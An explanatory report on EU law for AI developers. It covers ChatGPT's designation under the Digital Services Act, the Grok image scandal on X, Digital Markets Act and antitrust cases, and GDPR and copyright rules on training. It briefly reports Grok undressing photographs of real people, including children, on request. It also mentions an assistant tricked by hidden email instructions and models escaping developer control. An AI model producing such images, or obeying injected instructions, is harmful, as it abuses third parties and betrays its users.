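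Such a line would be hard to draw in practice. ChatGPT often decides for itself whether to search, and what it finds stays in the conversation and influences later answers. The DSA also requires a designated company to assess its service's "related systems", and the European Commission says it can now investigate these. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function may well be one. This seems right at least for the model that writes the answers, since OpenAI could hardly assess the risks of its search results without assessing the model. Whether a long personal conversation with no web search is covered is more doubtful.

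The European Commission gives OpenAI four months from the day it was notified to start meeting its duties for ChatGPT, "i.e. by January 2027". If the Commission notified OpenAI on the day of the announcement, the four months end on 31 December 2026. The Commission has not published the notification date, so the deadline could be slightly later. The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* put the deadline at the end of December. MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU’s DSA* (2026) put it at the end of November, which would leave only three months and looks like a mistake.

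### What OpenAI has to do

OpenAI must assess the systemic risks that arise in the EU from ChatGPT's design, functioning and use. The law's list includes risks from illegal content and risks to elections, minors, fundamental rights, public security and people's physical and mental well-being. OpenAI must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks it finds.

It must repeat the assessment every year and before introducing any function likely to have a critical impact on these risks. The law firm Slaughter and May expects this to be harder for AI companies than for older online services, because their products change often and they have little guidance. It is unclear whether replacing the model behind ChatGPT would count as a new function. A routine update probably would not, but a feature that let the chatbot act as a romantic companion probably would.

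A case against Meta gives some idea of how thorough the assessment has to be. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on 3 December, the European Commission objected that Meta had not properly assessed the severity and probability of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, and had paid too little attention to particular tactics, such as AI-generated images of public figures appearing to recommend an investment. By that standard, OpenAI would need to find out which questions about elections ChatGPT gets wrong, how often, and whether its safeguards help, rather than just write that it sometimes makes errors.

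Independent auditors must check OpenAI's compliance every year, and the company must have a compliance team that is separate from its other operations. It has three months after receiving the audit report to publish its risk assessment, so the public may not see the first assessment before 2028.

Vermeulen and Lemoine describe two ways for researchers to get data. Vetted researchers can request internal data to study systemic risks. Other researchers, including those at non-profits, can collect whatever is publicly accessible on the service. Access to public data is much less useful for ChatGPT than for a social network, because conversations are private and there is no public feed. Access to internal data could be useful. The non-profit AlgorithmWatch is already using it to investigate whether the AI summaries in Google's search results take readers away from news sites, and OpenAI also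 has to consider media pluralism. Research cited by Verfassungsblog found that people click through to websites about 96% less often from chatbots than from traditional search.

The timing of the advertising register is awkward for OpenAI, which began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in Europe in August. According to PPC Land (2026), OpenAI initially chose them by conversation topic, the user's general location and device type. The public register must show each advertisement, who placed it, when it ran, how the advertiser targeted it and how many people it reached, and keep this information for a year after the advertisement last appeared. A journalist could, for instance, use it to discover that a lender had targeted conversations about debt.

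PPC Land also lists the DSA's ban on showing minors advertisements based on profiling. That ban applies to online platforms, so it probably does not bind ChatGPT as a search engine. Designated services must also offer at least one version of their recommendations that does not use profiling, but Bassini notes that nobody has established when a chatbot "recommends" something. The answer could matter a great deal for a product that adapts its replies to what users have told it before.

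Breaches can lead to fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover, twice the maximum percentage for breaking the AI Act's rules on models. Fines are unlikely to come soon. The Commission fined the Chinese marketplace Temu €200 million in May 2026, about two years after designating it. At that pace, OpenAI would not face a fine before the second half of 2028.

### Two risk assessments for one product

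OpenAI already has to assess systemic risks under the AI Act, but the AI Act and the Digital Services Act use "systemic risk" to mean rather different things. The risks and timing in the table's AI Act column come from the Code of Practice.

| | AI Act | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| What OpenAI assesses | Its most capable models | ChatGPT as a service |
| Trigger | Capabilities, presumed above 10^25 FLOP | Designation, from 45 million monthly EU users |
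| Main risks | Weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation | Illegal content, rights, elections, public security, minors, well-being |
| Timing | Before release, and again if events undermine the result | Every year, and before critical new functions |
| Outside scrutiny | Mainly the AI Office | The Commission, auditors and researchers |

Recital 118 of the AI Act is meant to prevent duplication with the DSA. A model embedded in a designated platform or search engine is subject to the DSA's risk-management rules, so the authorities should presume that the company has met the corresponding duties in the AI Act, unless significant systemic risks emerge that the DSA does not cover.

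This probably won't save OpenAI much work. The DSA was not designed for models that help someone build a biological weapon or escape their developer's control, which are the risks for which the AI Act requires the most testing. OpenAI also sells its models through an API to customers who don't use ChatGPT. A recital cannot cancel a duty that an article imposes. In *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine*, the law firm Burges Salmon expects companies to need substantial effort to work out where the two sets of duties overlap or conflict.

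Some evidence can be used under both the AI Act and the DSA. If OpenAI tests how well a model can change people's political opinions, the result belongs in the model report under the AI Act and in the elections section of the DSA risk assessment. But the DSA assessment would also have to consider how ChatGPT's memory, interface and advertising change the risk, which a test of the model alone cannot show. The Commission enforces both laws, which should make it easier to avoid asking for the same material twice, although under the DSA it has to cooperate with the Irish media regulator on ChatGPT.

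Critics worry more about gaps in the rules than about duplication. Christel Schaldemose, a Danish Social Democrat who helped negotiate the DSA in the European Parliament, told Politico that ChatGPT is "much more than a search engine". She fears that emotional dependency and addictive design are not covered by the law's strongest duties. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now thinks the guidance under the AI Act focuses more on "so-called existential risks" than on fundamental rights.

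A teenager's dependency on a chatbot may be a systemic risk under the AI Act. The Next Web concludes that it is not, but the Act's definition extends to public health, and the Code's list of four risks is not exhaustive. The Next Web also concludes that dependency is not clearly a systemic risk under the DSA. The DSA is still the more natural place to deal with it, because dependency develops over months of using a particular product. Bassini believes the Commission can now require OpenAI to build protections for mental well-being into ChatGPT, possibly including emergency measures when a user is in immediate danger. The scope of the designation determines whether it can do so for all conversations.

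### Grok and the images on X

Grok is easier to classify because it was built into X, which the Commission had designated as a very large online platform in April 2023. X was therefore already subject to the Act's heaviest duties. A Commission source told Agence Europe that ChatGPT would have been treated differently if it had been part of a social network "as Grok is".

In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could upload or choose a photograph of a real person and have Grok undress them with a short written instruction. Some of these people were children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a figure of at least 23,000 sexualised images of children from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. Many of the images appeared directly on X, where other people could see and share them. So even when Grok made an image, X was spreading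 content to the public, which is the activity the DSA was written to regulate.

On 26 January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into Grok and X's systems for recommending posts. X has published three annual risk reports, and Vergnolle found that none of them assessed Grok. In one, X called child abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but rated its spread a low risk.

Vergnolle distinguishes three variants of Grok and argues that it is either part of X or a related system, and that X had to assess it either way. This is hard to dispute for the version that replies to posts on X. An image editor that anyone can use on anyone else's photograph also seems a clear example of a function that needs an assessment before launch. X could more plausibly dispute that it had to assess Grok's separate app and website, which people can use without opening the social network. If the Commission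 includes these as related systems, OpenAI will find it harder to maintain that ChatGPT's conversations are unrelated to its search function.

The investigation was still open on 3 December 2026, more than ten months after it began, and the Commission had not announced preliminary findings, the step before a final decision. In the Temu case, the Commission reached that step after nine months. X reached an agreement with the Commission in July, but Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026) shows that this concerned a separate case, in which the Commission had fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaches such as an inadequate advertising register.

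Vergnolle sees the case as a test of the whole DSA, because if the Commission cannot act effectively against child abuse images, which are plainly illegal, it will find it harder to act on disinformation or addictive design. She also wonders whether the EU needed the AI Act's new ban on tools that make intimate images without consent, when it could have enforced its existing rules. That is a fair question about Grok on X, but most "nudification" apps have far fewer than 45 million users in the EU, so the DSA's duty to assess systemic risks would not have applied to them.

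### Which chatbots could be next?

Chatbots inside other designated services are in much the same position as Grok. Google and Microsoft already have to assess their search engines, which include AI answers. Google Search has 364 million monthly users in the EU, and Bing has 119 million. Meta's assistant in WhatsApp is a harder case because the Commission designated WhatsApp for Channels, a feature for broadcasting to the public, which has little to do with a private exchange with an assistant.

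Standalone assistants that search the web, such as Claude or the Gemini app, could also be designated if enough people use them for searching. Burges Salmon advises companies with large numbers of European users to assume that they will eventually be designated. Search engine providers must publish their user numbers at least every six months, which is how ChatGPT came to the Commission's attention. A company that doesn't consider its assistant a search engine may not publish these numbers, so the Commission would have to ask for them. Designation could also have consequences under competition law, since Vermeulen and Lemoine think it makes gatekeeper status for OpenAI more plausible.

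A chatbot that searches the web has only the DSA's general duties if it has fewer than 45 million users. One that neither searches the web nor shares users' content can fall outside the DSA entirely, however many people use it. A companion app that holds only private conversations could therefore be exempt, even if most of its users were teenagers. If the app let users publish the characters they create, it might count as an online platform, but that designation would be based on the published characters, and it would still be uncertain whether the DSA covered the conversations.

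## Can competition rules limit the power of large AI developers?

EU competition rules limit how companies that run phone platforms, search engines, messaging apps and cloud services can treat rival AI companies. The rules have done much less to limit companies whose power comes mainly from their models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. These companies stand to gain from several of the current cases. The European Commission uses two sets of rules. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) gives designated companies fixed duties. Under ordinary antitrust law, the Commission must show that a company abused a dominant position or made an agreement that restricts competition.

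### How the Digital Markets Act works

The DMA covers ten kinds of "core platform service": intermediaries (such as marketplaces and app stores), search engines, social networks, video-sharing platforms, messaging services, operating systems, web browsers, virtual assistants, cloud computing and online advertising. Generative AI is not on the list, which the EU settled shortly before ChatGPT's launch. To add a service, the Commission would have to propose an amendment for the Parliament and the Council to adopt.

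A company that offers a listed service and passes certain numerical thresholds must notify the Commission within two months, as Kirkwood (2026) explains in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight to Cloud*. The Commission then has 45 working days to designate it as a gatekeeper. After a market investigation, it can also designate a company that does not pass the thresholds.

Gatekeepers have six months to comply with the duties, which include giving rivals access to features of their operating systems and not ranking their own products above rivals' products. The Commission does not have to prove that a particular practice harmed competition, a requirement that often slows antitrust cases. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide annual turnover, or 20% for repeated breaches. In July 2026 the Commission fined Google for favouring its own services in search results and for restricting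 how app developers could direct customers to cheaper offers, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026). The two fines totalled less than 0.3% of the annual turnover of Google's parent company, Alphabet.

### How AI can come under the Act

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) applies most easily to AI that is part of a designated service. For example, the Commission's 2026 review of the DMA treated the AI answers in Google Search as covered. This route reaches only companies that are already gatekeepers.

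A chatbot that searches the web could also count as a search engine in its own right. ChatGPT's designation under the DSA does not apply under the DMA, but the argument is easier to make there. The DMA takes its definition of a search engine from an older regulation, which requires only a "digital service" rather than an intermediary service.

The Commission is also considering whether some AI services are virtual assistants, which the DMA defines as software that responds to requests by giving access to other services or controlling connected devices. A chatbot that orders a taxi through another company's app seems to fit this definition, but one that only drafts a letter does not. More chatbots will meet the definition as developers turn them into agents.

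Designating cloud services would affect AI less directly, through the computers that developers rent to train and run their models. Amending the list would let the EU write duties specifically for AI, such as fair access to a model for companies that build on it. But this would take years, and legislators would have to define a market that changes every few months.

### Could OpenAI become a gatekeeper?

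OpenAI is large enough, but it has not been large for long enough. The table applies the thresholds to ChatGPT.

| Test | Threshold | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the company | €7.5 billion in annual EU turnover for three years, or a market value of €75 billion | Passes, since investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion in October 2025 |
| Consumers | 45 million monthly users in the EU | Very likely passes, with 159.1 million for search alone |
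| Business users | 10,000 a year in the EU | Passes as a search engine, uncertain as a virtual assistant |
| Duration | Enough users of both kinds in each of the last three financial years | Fails as a search engine until the end of 2027 |

Whether ChatGPT meets the threshold of 10,000 European business users depends on its category, because the DMA counts them differently for each one. A search engine's business users are the companies whose websites it indexes, and a web-wide index includes far more than enough of them. A virtual assistant's business users are the developers who offer their software through it, and ChatGPT may have fewer than 10,000 of those.

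OpenAI added web search to ChatGPT in late October 2024, so 2025 is the first full year that can count. If the numbers stay high, OpenAI would pass the test for 2025, 2026 and 2027 and would have to notify the Commission by the end of February 2028. The duties could apply towards the end of that year.

A market investigation would not be much faster. The one into Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services took almost 13 months. If the Commission opened an investigation into ChatGPT in January 2027 and it took as long, OpenAI would have to comply from about August 2028. The DMA also lets the Commission impose a smaller set of duties on a company that can be expected to become entrenched in the near future, a description that fits OpenAI quite well.

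If OpenAI were designated a gatekeeper for search, it would have to rank results fairly, share search data with competitors and get users' consent before combining their personal data across certain services. It would not have to give competitors access to its models or charge reasonable prices for its API. Anthropic would be even harder to designate, because it earns much of its money by selling model access to businesses. That might count as cloud computing, which the DMA defines as access to a shared pool of computing resources. But Anthropic could argue that its customers buy the use of a model rather than access to the computers it runs on.

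### WhatsApp and rival chatbots

In October 2025 Meta changed WhatsApp's business terms to bar AI companies from offering general assistants through it, which left Meta's own assistant as the only one on the app. The DMA requires WhatsApp, as a designated messaging service, to connect with rival messaging apps, but it doesn't require WhatsApp to carry rival chatbots. The Commission therefore opened an antitrust case.

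Meta then offered to readmit its rivals for a fee. The Commission's competition chief, Teresa Ribera, called the fee "not economically sustainable for competitors", as Chan (2026) reported in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*. On 9 June 2026 the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days. The Straits Times' *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free* (2026) describes the order as the first interim measure of its kind since 2019. The order lasts until the investigation ends or June 2029, whichever comes first, and the investigation has no deadline.

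Meta said it would appeal. It argued that other companies can do without WhatsApp, that chatbots strain its technical systems and that its fee had restored access. The Commission rejected all three arguments, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. The first argument is fairly persuasive for OpenAI, since ChatGPT already has a large European audience of its own, but much weaker for a little-known start-up. The Irish Sun's *Meta told to give competing AI chatbots WhatsApp access* mentions two small companies, Agentik and The Interaction Company, which makes an assistant called Poke.

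Meta also complains that OpenAI and other very large companies can now use a product for free that many European businesses pay for. The complaint is fair, because the order does not distinguish between companies by size. But the order only restores the terms that Meta had set, including free service messages. The Commission could have limited free access to small companies, but consumers would then have had fewer assistants to choose from, and Meta's strongest competitors would still have had to pay.

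### Android and rival assistants

About 60% of mobile users in the EU have an Android phone. Google's assistant, Gemini, can listen for a spoken command, read what is on the screen and operate other apps, but assistants that users install themselves mostly cannot. The Commission fears that Google will use its control of Android to gain control of the market for AI assistants, however good competing assistants are.

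On 16 July 2026 it adopted a binding decision under the DMA, which already required Google to give rivals access to Android's features but left the details open. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, a set of questions and answers on Android, lists 11 features. They let an assistant:

- start when the user speaks a command or holds down the home button
- use information from the screen, the phone's sensors and other apps, if the user agrees
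- carry out tasks in those apps, such as ordering the items on a shopping list
- use the phone's processor and the small AI models stored on it

Google has to provide all this free of charge by 1 August 2027, with an extra year to let several assistants listen for their own commands at the same time. The proceedings could not lead to a fine, but Google can be fined if it does not comply with the decision. Google announced an appeal on 29 September, saying the decision would "weaken vital security protections on Android" (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data*). The decision stays in force during an appeal unless the EU courts suspend it.

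Google's security concern is reasonable. An assistant that can read messages and operate a banking app could do serious damage if a criminal tricked it with instructions hidden in an email. But Gemini carries the same kind of risk, so the concern is a reason to test every assistant rather than to reserve the features for Google's.

The Commission responded by letting Google require certification for five of the features. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis of the decision, points out that rivals need these five most, because they let an assistant understand what the user is doing and act on it. Google can certify its competitors itself or approve the organisation that does so, and it can temporarily suspend an assistant it considers harmful. In an earlier decision about Apple, the Commission insisted that a gatekeeper must not choose who benefits from access. The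 certifier must decide within four weeks, but criteria such as being "adequately hardened against key agentic risks" are open to dispute. A certifier that Google neither appoints nor approves would have protected users just as well without Google's conflict of interest.

OpenAI and Anthropic could benefit quickly, since they already have capable assistants and can afford a long certification process. A small European developer may gain more in relative terms, because it has no other way to reach most phone users, but a rejected application would also hurt it more. The small developer could build its assistant on another company's model, so it would not need a frontier developer's resources.

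The decision could also delay new features. When Google adds a function to one of the 11 features, it must offer the function to rivals and its own services at the same time. This removes Google's head start, but also gives it a reason to launch the function later in the EU or not at all. Apple has already held back some features in Europe and blamed the DMA. Companies that do this are choosing to delay rather than share, but their European customers still have to wait.

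### Google's search data

Google has had more than 90% of the European search market for decades. It learns from every search which results people click on, and uses this to improve later searches. The Commission worries that this advantage will carry over to AI chatbots, because a chatbot has to find the right web pages before it can answer questions about recent events.

The DMA requires Google to share anonymised search data with other search engines. According to the European Commission's questions and answers on search data, Google's initial offer left out between 90% and 100% of unique queries, excluded chatbots, and had no meaningful uptake. A second decision of 16 July therefore specifies which data Google must share and includes chatbots that search the web. Sharing must begin in January 2027 (European Commission, *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on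 Android*, 2026).

Google is appealing against this decision too, and says it would have to share people's "private search history without sufficient anonymization". The danger is real. In 2006 the American company AOL published search records in which it had replaced users' names with numbers, and reporters identified a woman by reading all the queries under one number. The Commission's method is designed to prevent this:

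1. Google removes usernames, internet addresses and exact times, so that nobody can readily tell which queries came from the same person.
2. It deletes queries that are unusually long or contain rare terms, such as full names, street addresses or account numbers.
3. It generalises or deletes records until each user shares their location, device type and language with at least 999 others. For 95% of users, the group has at least 29,000 members.

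Recipients must also keep the data separate from other datasets, refrain from trying to identify anyone and pass independent audits. These contractual rules are the weaker part of the protection, since auditors may discover a leak only after it has happened, and nobody can recall leaked data. Still, the dataset does not contain the individual histories that made the AOL records so revealing. Google's objection is less convincing because its own offer removed almost everything useful. The Commission can also change the method if tests show that it does not work.

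Recipients may use the data to improve their search technology but not to train general-purpose models. For example, OpenAI could use the data to help ChatGPT find better web pages, but not to train its next GPT model. This limit may be hard to enforce when the same company develops both search technology and general-purpose models.

To qualify, a company needs at least 50,000 monthly search users in the EU. It must also have offered search there for two years, or be less than two years old and have raised more than €50 million. OpenAI has probably just met the two-year requirement. Anthropic, founded in 2021, added web search to Claude only in 2025, so it apparently cannot qualify until 2027. European search engines such as Ecosia and Qwant should qualify easily.

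The pricing rules favour small companies. Google can charge for the extra cost of preparing and sending the data, plus a reasonable return. It may add a further margin for a recipient large enough to meet the gatekeeper thresholds, but never for a small or medium-sized company. Small recipients still have to pay for yearly audits, and no company can receive the data for more than five years.

### Publishers and Google's AI answers

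Google also has an advantage in the content it can use. In December 2025 the Commission opened an antitrust investigation into whether Google uses publishers' articles in its AI answers without paying them fairly or letting them refuse. A news site that blocks Google's search crawler disappears from the results and loses traffic that most publishers depend on. The Commission is also examining whether Google trains its models on YouTube videos while forbidding rival developers to do so.

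The investigation still appears to be open. An obvious remedy would be to let publishers keep their articles out of AI answers without losing their place in ordinary search results. They could then negotiate a price for the use of their articles. Google replied that the case could hold back innovation in a very competitive market. AI developers do compete strongly, but this does not help a publisher that depends on Google for most of its readers.

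Publishers would gain most from such a remedy. OpenAI would also benefit, because it pays some publishers for licences while Google can obtain similar material through its search engine. Small European developers might gain from access to YouTube videos, but they would be worse off if the case made paid licences the norm, since large companies can afford more licences.

### Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services

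On 8 December 2026 the Commission designated Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure as gatekeepers, the first cloud services to come under the DMA. Kirkwood puts their shares of the global market at about 28% and 21%, ahead of Google Cloud at 14%. They had not been designated earlier because cloud companies sell mostly to other companies, which makes individual users hard to count.

The European Commission argues that many businesses depend on Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services and find it hard to leave, partly because each service has its own technical features. AI makes this dependence worse. *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026), a press release on the Commission's preliminary findings in June, describes the companies' AI tools and partnerships as "a decisive factor in cloud procurement". For instance, a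 hospital might choose Azure for a particular AI model and then find that moving its patient records elsewhere would be too expensive.

The two companies have until June 2027 to comply. They must let customers transfer their data continuously and in real time, and must not restrict switching between software services offered through their clouds. Kirkwood notes that few of the DMA's other duties were written with cloud computing in mind. A third investigation, into whether the duties suit the cloud market, is still under way.

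According to the Chinese news agency Xinhua, Amazon considers the decision wrong in fact and law and plans to challenge it in court. Microsoft objects that the Commission ignored the growing power of Google Cloud (Foo, 2026, *Amazon and Microsoft ordered to comply with EU’s Big Tech gatekeeper rules*). This complaint has some force for AI, because Google makes its own frontier models and chips as well as running a large cloud, but it supports investigating Google too rather than exempting Azure.

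Google Cloud could be one of the main winners, since it can now attract customers from AWS and Azure more easily without having the same duties. European cloud companies could also win customers, but they had only 15% of the European market in 2024 and may lack the capacity to take on large ones. For a small AI developer, being able to switch providers is useful mainly as a bargaining tool, and it does not help if no other provider has enough spare chips.

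### Investments in model developers

Microsoft has invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have done the same in Anthropic. EU merger law applies only if one company acquires control of another, and normally only if both have enough turnover. In 2024 the Commission concluded that Microsoft had not acquired control of OpenAI. The DMA requires gatekeepers to tell the Commission about planned acquisitions of digital companies, but not about investments that give them no control.

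A company can also get much of what it wants from a start-up without buying it. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the AI developer Inflection and paid for a licence to its models. The Commission thought this could count as a merger, and seven member states asked it to investigate. That September, in a case about a cancer-testing company, the Court of Justice ruled that the Commission cannot review a merger at the request of member states that have no power to review it themselves. The seven states withdrew their requests, and the Commission dropped the matter.

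Antitrust law can still apply to the contracts that come with an investment. If a cloud company required a developer to use only its cloud, or to sell its models only there, the Commission could examine whether this shut out competitors. It asked Microsoft and OpenAI about exclusivity clauses in 2024. Since then, it has made more progress by treating AI partnerships as evidence of cloud companies' power, as it did when designating AWS and Azure, than by challenging the partnerships themselves.

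## What do data protection and copyright law say about training a model?

Data protection and copyright law both let developers train models on material from the internet without asking everyone concerned, but both set conditions. Data protection law requires a developer to weigh its own interests against those of the people whose data it uses, and copyright law requires it to leave out works whose owners have reserved their rights. The Court of Justice had not ruled on AI training under either law by early December 2026, and much therefore depends on guidance, national judgments and one adviser's opinion.

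### Legitimate interest as a basis for training

The GDPR requires a legal basis for every use of personal data. Consent is one, but a developer that copies billions of web pages cannot ask everyone mentioned on them. Developers therefore mostly rely on *legitimate interest*, which allows an organisation to use personal data without consent if its reasons are good enough and the effects on people do not outweigh them.

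The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national data protection authorities and issues guidance on the GDPR. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), which the Irish authority had requested, applies the usual three-step test to AI models:

1. The developer must have an interest that is lawful, clearly described and real rather than speculative. Building a chatbot to assist users can qualify.
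2. It must need the personal data for that purpose. If it could achieve the same with less data or in a less intrusive way, it fails the test.
3. The interests and rights of the people concerned must not override the developer's interest.

The third step is usually the hardest. It depends partly on what people could reasonably expect when they or someone else put their information online. A minister who publishes a speech can expect strangers to analyse it, but someone who described their divorce on a small forum 15 years ago probably did not expect a company to train a chatbot on it, and may not remember the post. The EDPB tells authorities to consider the kind of website, its privacy settings and whether people know that their data are online.

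If the balance seems to go against the developer, the developer can add safeguards, such as leaving out certain websites or letting people object before training starts. These safeguards must go beyond what the GDPR already requires, so keeping the data secure does not count.

The opinion does not deal with sensitive data, such as information about health, religion or sexual orientation. The GDPR forbids the use of such data unless a special exception applies, for example because the person has clearly made the information public, so legitimate interest is not enough. A developer who copies a large part of the web will almost certainly collect some sensitive data that no exception covers, and this is probably the weakest point in developers' legal position.

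### When a model contains personal data

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information, but the EDPB says a trained model does not always count as anonymous. A model's parameters can "absorb" personal data that someone can later extract, even though they are not a list of records. Authorities therefore have to decide case by case whether a model is anonymous.

For a model to count as anonymous, the likelihood that someone could extract training data about a person directly from it must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood of obtaining such data by querying it, even by accident. Both assessments must take account of all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use. Some models can never count as anonymous, such as one fine-tuned on recordings of a person's voice in order to imitate it.

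A developer can support its claim by showing that it filtered personal data out of the training material, or that it used techniques such as differential privacy, which adds random noise during training to limit the influence of any one person's data. It can also test its model with attacks such as membership inference, in which testers try to work out whether a particular person's data were in the training set. The EDPB warns that withstanding known attacks does not show that a model would withstand others.

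Developers need stronger evidence of anonymity for an open-weight model than for one that only their own employees can use. A filter on a chatbot's answers can stop users from obtaining someone's address, but anyone with the model's parameters can bypass it.

Today's large general-purpose models seem unlikely to pass this test. The likelihood must be insignificant for every person in the training data, yet most chatbots can give a famous footballer's birthplace without searching the web. If a model contains personal data, people can in principle ask the developer to correct or delete information about them. But nobody can simply look up one person in billions of parameters, and it is unclear whether blocking the chatbot from mentioning that person would be enough to comply.

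### Using a model that someone else trained unlawfully

A company that builds on another's model does not automatically break the GDPR if the developer trained it unlawfully. But if the model still contains personal data, the EDPB expects the company to have made an appropriate check before using it.

The Lyon company that makes the recruitment tool should check where the Californian developer got its data and whether an authority or a court has found that the training broke the law. The check should be more thorough if the company's use of the model poses greater risks to people, and ranking job applicants is riskier than correcting their spelling. The company would find it hard to defend itself if it ignored a well-publicised ruling against the developer.

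The opinion does not give a company a right to the information it needs for this check, so a small company may have to rely on what the developer publishes or agrees to disclose, as with the AI Act's high-risk rules. A company that only sends requests through an API could argue that it needs no such check because the developer runs the model. This argument would not work for a company that runs a downloaded model on its own servers.

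The EDPB considers that if a developer trained a model unlawfully but then made it truly anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to the model's operation and the earlier breach does not affect later users. The GDPR still applies to any personal data that people type into the finished product.

When the same company trains and uses the model, the EDPB leaves the consequences to be decided case by case. Authorities can fine the company or order it to delete the data it used unlawfully. If milder measures would not work, they can order it to delete the whole model. Such an order would also affect every company that had built a product on the model, however careful its checks had been.

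### What national authorities and courts have done

Italy's data protection authority took the strongest action against OpenAI. After temporarily banning ChatGPT in 2023, it fined the company €15 million in December 2024. It found that OpenAI had trained its models on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis, had not told people enough about this, had failed to report a data breach and had no proper age checks. It also ordered a six-month information campaign. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and challenged it. A court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026, so the case offers little support to other authorities.

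Italy could act because OpenAI had no main office in the EU at the time. Once a company has one, the authority in that country takes the lead. The Irish authority leads for OpenAI, Google, Meta and X, so it had strong reason to ask the EDPB for its opinion.

In August 2024 the Irish data protection authority went to court to stop X from training Grok on its European users' public posts. X agreed to suspend the practice and later to stop using the posts it had collected that summer. In April 2025 the authority opened an inquiry into Grok's training.

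Meta, by contrast, went ahead with its plan to train on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. It paused the plan in June 2024 at the Irish authority's request and resumed a year later after changing it. In May 2025, the Higher Regional Court in Cologne refused a German consumer association's request for an injunction and accepted that Meta could rely on legitimate interest. Meta had announced the plan well in advance, used only public posts by adults, and let users object or make their posts private.

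The Cologne judgment shows how a developer can pass the third step, but the court ruled in urgent proceedings without fully examining the evidence. Its reasoning also fits Meta better than a developer that scrapes the open web. Meta can send its users a notice and an objection form, whereas OpenAI cannot contact most of the people named in its training data.

### The proposal to ease the rules for AI

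The EU is considering whether to settle the question of legitimate interest by law. The proposal to do so is part of the Digital Omnibus, which is separate from the AI Omnibus that amended the AI Act in July 2026, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains in *EU AI Act* (2026). The Commission proposed both in November 2025, but the changes to the GDPR have been much more controversial, and disagreement among member states delayed a vote planned for June.

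The member states agreed their position on 21 October, according to the Council of the European Union's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They want to keep the current definition of personal data but make AI training easier, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, whose members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to *Data Privacy Ranking*, by the campaign website GDPR-OMNIBUS. The existing rules apply until the two sides agree and the changes take effect.

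The most contested provision is a new article on AI (88c in the Commission's proposal, 88bis in the Council's text). The privacy group noyb, in *EU Member States approve “digital expropriation”* (2026), says the article would automatically treat companies as having an overriding legitimate interest when they train or use AI. This would cover people who have never been the company's customers and messages they wrote decades ago. The article refers to people's right to object and companies' general duty to follow the GDPR, but noyb points out that these apply anyway.

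If noyb, a campaign group, reads the text correctly, the change would largely remove the third step of the test. At present a developer has to show that people's interests do not override its own. The new rule would usually assume that they do not, and a person or an authority would have to explain why that assumption was wrong. Noyb's claim that companies could use data "with virtually no restrictions" seems too strong, since a legal basis is only one of the GDPR's requirements. Developers would still have to inform people, keep data secure and collect no more than they need. But noyb's main point is fair, because the balancing test is the part of the law that most directly protects people who never agreed to the use of their data.

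Tomas Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (netzpolitik.org, 2026) also describes the Council's position as opening personal data to AI training. Ireland, which led the negotiations, rejects the criticism. Its foreign minister, Helen McEntee, said the agreement simplifies the rules while "maintaining high standards for data privacy and citizens' rights", according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). A better argument for the change is that developers already rely on legitimate interest and the EDPB accepts that they can, so a clear rule would prevent years of litigation. But that would justify writing the legitimate interest test into law with specific safeguards, rather than assuming that training passes it.

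### The copyright exception and its opt-out

Training also raises a copyright problem, because copying a work normally requires the rightholder's permission. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive makes an exception for text and data mining. The directive defines text and data mining as automated analysis of digital text and data to generate information, such as "patterns, trends and correlations".

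To rely on the exception, a developer must have lawful access to the works it mines, keep copies only as long as the mining requires, and exclude works whose rightholders have reserved their rights. Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions have a separate exception for scientific research, which rightholders cannot opt out of.

For works on the internet, owners should reserve their rights in a machine-readable way. Many use robots.txt, a file that lists the parts of a website automated visitors should not access. It is less clear whether a sentence in a website's terms of use is enough. In a case about a photograph in a training dataset, the Higher Regional Court in Hamburg decided in December 2025 that such a sentence was not machine-readable in 2021, when the copying took place. The answer could be different for copying done today, since language models can read terms of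 use.

The opt-out gives many authors little control over whether developers train on their work. The owner of a website controls its robots.txt file, but the author of a work often does not own the site. A photographer who sells a picture to a magazine depends on the magazine, and on everyone else who has reposted the picture, to opt out. An opt-out also comes too late for models that developers have already trained.

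Lawyers disagree about whether the exception covers generative AI. The definition fits quite well, since a language model learns statistical patterns from text. The AI Act also supports this reading, because it requires model developers to respect reservations made under the exception, which would make little sense if the exception did not apply to them. But the legislators of 2019 were thinking of software that analyses works, not software that can write competing ones.

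### The copyright policy and the training-data summary

Under the AI Act, every provider of a general-purpose model must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, even if it qualifies for the open-source exemption. The European Commission says that, as part of the policy, providers must use state-of-the-art technologies to identify and respect rightsholders' reservations of rights.

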